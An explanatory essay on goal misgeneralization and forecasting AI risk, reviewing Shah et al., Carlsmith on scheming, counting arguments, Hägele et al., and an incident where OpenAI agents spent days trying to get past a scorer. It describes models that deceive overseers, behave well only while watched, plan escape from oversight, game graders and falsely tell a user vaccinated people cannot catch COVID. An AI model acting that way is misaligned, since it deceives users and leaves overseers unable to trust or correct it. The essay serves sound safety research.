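Shah and colleagues explain how a misgeneralized goal could lead to deception by comparing two very knowledgeable and intelligent models. One does the task as its designers intended, while the other has an undesired goal but behaves well for now because it knows that people may otherwise shut it down. The two act identically in training, so even a correct reward can't favor the intended model, and the deceptive one may be planning to escape oversight.

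This argument assumes a lot about the deceptive model. The model must plan towards a goal, understand that people are monitoring it, care about results far enough in the future to make waiting worthwhile, and be able to keep up the deception. The argument shows that training could produce such a model if these conditions hold, but not how likely that is.

Shah and colleagues also describe a less exotic scenario. An assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants keeps booking them there during the pandemic, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The assistant needs a wrong goal and the ability to persuade, but no long-term plot, and the harm is worse than a game agent missing a coin but less than a catastrophe.

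In the most extreme story in "Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022), a programming assistant wants people to click "merge" on its code. It writes useful code until it understands its situation well enough to hack other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah et al. call this story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

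*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands its training and performs well in it as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming is about 25% if a model is goal-directed, somewhat better than human level, aware of its situation, and trained with current methods on varied, long tasks in the real world. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a forecaster would also need the probability that these conditions hold and the probability that the scheme succeeds.

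Proxy pursuit matters to Carlsmith's estimate because training might instill a proxy goal that reaches beyond the current episode before the model understands training. That goal could later give the model a reason to scheme. But Carlsmith also lists reasons this might not happen. Until the model understands training, training penalizes such a goal whenever it lowers reward. Afterwards, a schemer has to do extra reasoning, which may hurt its performance. Scheming may also fail to protect the model's goal, since training keeps changing the network.

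### Can we infer a goal by counting?

One common argument for pessimism is that many different goals would produce good behavior in training. The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with an AI that learned to paint a barn red. The AI might care about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, and probably has a mixture of such drives. According to the site, these drives could lead to very different behavior once the AI is more intelligent or has more control over its surroundings.

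Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to inferring a network's likely goal from the number of goals that fit its training data. They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalize. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 19,999^99,999,008 functions that get all 992 right, and almost all of them fail on the remaining sums. Networks learn to add anyway, so training doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit.

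Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a countable goal separate from its behavior. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate, though his has more conditions attached. Even if they are right, an AI could still pursue a proxy without scheming. Their claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalizing as people want also does not fit the CoinRun result when the coin stayed in one place during training.

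One commenter on their post, writing after the 2025 book appeared, points out that moving the coin in about 2% of CoinRun levels fixed the problem, although an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels. That overstates the result, since more variation helped further, and agents in mazes often needed much more. But the commenter is right that the agents didn't learn an arbitrary rule. Even without the variation, they learned something closely tied to the reward, such as a direction, a corner or a color.

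Steven Byrnes replies in the same discussion that the comparison doesn't hold for a schemer, because almost any goal would lead a capable schemer to give the right answers in training. Its good answers are therefore little evidence of what its goal is. He adds that such scheming is far beyond a CoinRun agent, and he isn't sure it is a good way to think about today's language models either. If scheming were impossible for other reasons, he would agree that counting provides negligible evidence of doom.

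*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, argues that counting possible goals can't by itself settle how likely training is to produce a bad one. It gives the example of a random chord of a circle, and the probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius there, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. Likewise, the probability of a bad goal depends on how training selects goals. A commenter replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling. The poster answers that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would presumably give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The poster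 accepts that counting gives some evidence.

The game experiments are more helpful here than counting arguments because they show what training selects in particular settings. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. A prediction made before the test about which proxy an agent will learn could be refuted. Brown and Young's model makes such predictions for maze agents, but nobody has a comparable model for the long-term goals of advanced systems.

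In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith questions how severe the risk from strange motives is. He argues that they are a serious problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but that developers don't need to build such systems. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI with strange motives could be made safe this way, but shares their alarm that we might have to try. He discloses in the essay that he was about to join Anthropic.

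### Will failures look like industrial accidents?

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents, with unpredictable misbehavior more common than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They base this on their finding that language models' errors became more scattered in longer attempts.

Error-incoherence measures how much results vary, not whether a failure was competent, so it can't be used as 1 − p in the calculation above. Even if coherent failures prove rare, they could still do most of the harm.

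Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect scatter. Language models are dynamical systems, and systems that optimize one fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. This is another counting argument. Training doesn't pick dynamical systems at random, just as it doesn't pick at random from all functions that fit 992 sums, so the rarity of optimizers is weak evidence of how often training produces one. Their measurements support their forecast better than this argument does.

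An accident can also be catastrophic if the system controls something dangerous. A forecast of mostly incoherent failures is therefore reassuring only if the systems have limited access or people can stop them quickly.

### How much carries over from small game agents?

A correct reward can fail to determine which goal a network learns, whether the network is large or small. But training may produce the wrong policy much more or less often in large networks than in small ones, and Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work.

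One reason to expect a lower rate in language models is that they start RL with far more knowledge. The CoinRun agent started with random weights, and its training didn't require it to represent the coin as its goal, because running right was enough to reach it. A language model can represent what its designers want before RL begins, which should make the intended goal easier to learn.

However, a model can represent an aim without pursuing it. Pretraining also gives the model concepts of graders, tests and approval, which makes those proxies easier to learn too. Carlsmith notes that schemers and non-schemers alike would need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. They differ in which concept guides their actions. The OpenAI agents in July 2026 could read what their tasks required, but many still worked on getting past the scorer.

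In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) describes how researchers could show that training can bypass a concept a model already has. They would take a pretrained model that reliably recognizes red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would approach something else, such as purple objects. They would then repeat this success in many domains. The coin and maze agents can't provide this evidence because they had no pretraining.

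The game experiments are even less informative about concealment. A forecaster can see this from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(result if scheming is likely) / P(result if scheming is unlikely).

No CoinRun agent hid its goal, but this shouldn't change anyone's confidence that scheming is likely in advanced systems. The agents' network sees one frame at a time and has no memory, so it could not have hidden a goal. The result therefore had probability 1 whether or not scheming is likely, and the odds stay the same. Someone who started at 25% or 0.1% should stay there.

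The same applies to long-term planning and resistance to correction. Several of the maze agents had at most 200 steps to finish, and none could affect its later training. Sokoban networks show that small networks can plan, but those networks pursued the intended objective.

Varied training may also work less well on a schemer. Training on a few levels with a moved coin corrected an agent that was unaware it was in training, but a schemer could behave well whenever it recognized an attempt to correct it, so training would have nothing to penalize. Carlsmith suggests that developers could reduce the risk by searching hard for bad behavior and training against it before a model understands its situation.

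### How far should each finding move a forecast?

These are judgments, since none of the experiments measured the risk from advanced systems directly.

| Finding | Direction | How far | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a correct reward pursued proxies in several games | Raises the chance that advanced systems will too | Far for someone who thought a correct reward was enough, otherwise slightly | How often it happens and how much harm it does |
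| Varying the proxy in training often corrected the agents | Lowers the chance for proxies that developers can identify and vary | Moderately in simulations, less in the open world | Proxies nobody thought of, and models that recognize tests |
| Game agents and robots lost their skills after modest changes | Raises the chance of accidents from breakdown | Far for narrow agents, slightly for general-purpose models | What agents pursue when they keep their skills |
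| The CoinRun agent's behavior fits a reflex | Lowers the harm to expect from similar small agents | Slightly | Agents that plan |
| Sokoban networks learned to plan | Raises the chance that RL produces planning agents | Moderately | Whether those agents pursue proxies |
| Language models' errors were more scattered in longer attempts | Raises the expected share of inconsistent failures on long tasks | Slightly | Rare coherent failures that do great harm |
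| OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get past a scorer | Raises the chance of sustained coherent failures by language-model agents | Further than any of the game results, although it is one incident with a faulty training reward | Long-term power-seeking, and the rate under a correct reward |

The last finding deserves the most weight for current systems because it involved capable language models, real computers and several days of work, and so requires the least extrapolation. It also shows that a coherent failure can do serious harm without a hidden long-term goal, so even someone who gives scheming a probability of 0.1% should raise their forecast for this kind of failure.

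Evidence that agents pursue proxies is no reason to expect fewer accidents from breakdown. Suppose a company's agents meet a million unfamiliar situations a year and break down in 1% of them. The company should expect 10,000 breakdowns a year, however often the agents pursue a proxy in the other 990,000 situations. To forecast the harm from those breakdowns, the company needs to know what the agents control and how quickly someone can stop them.
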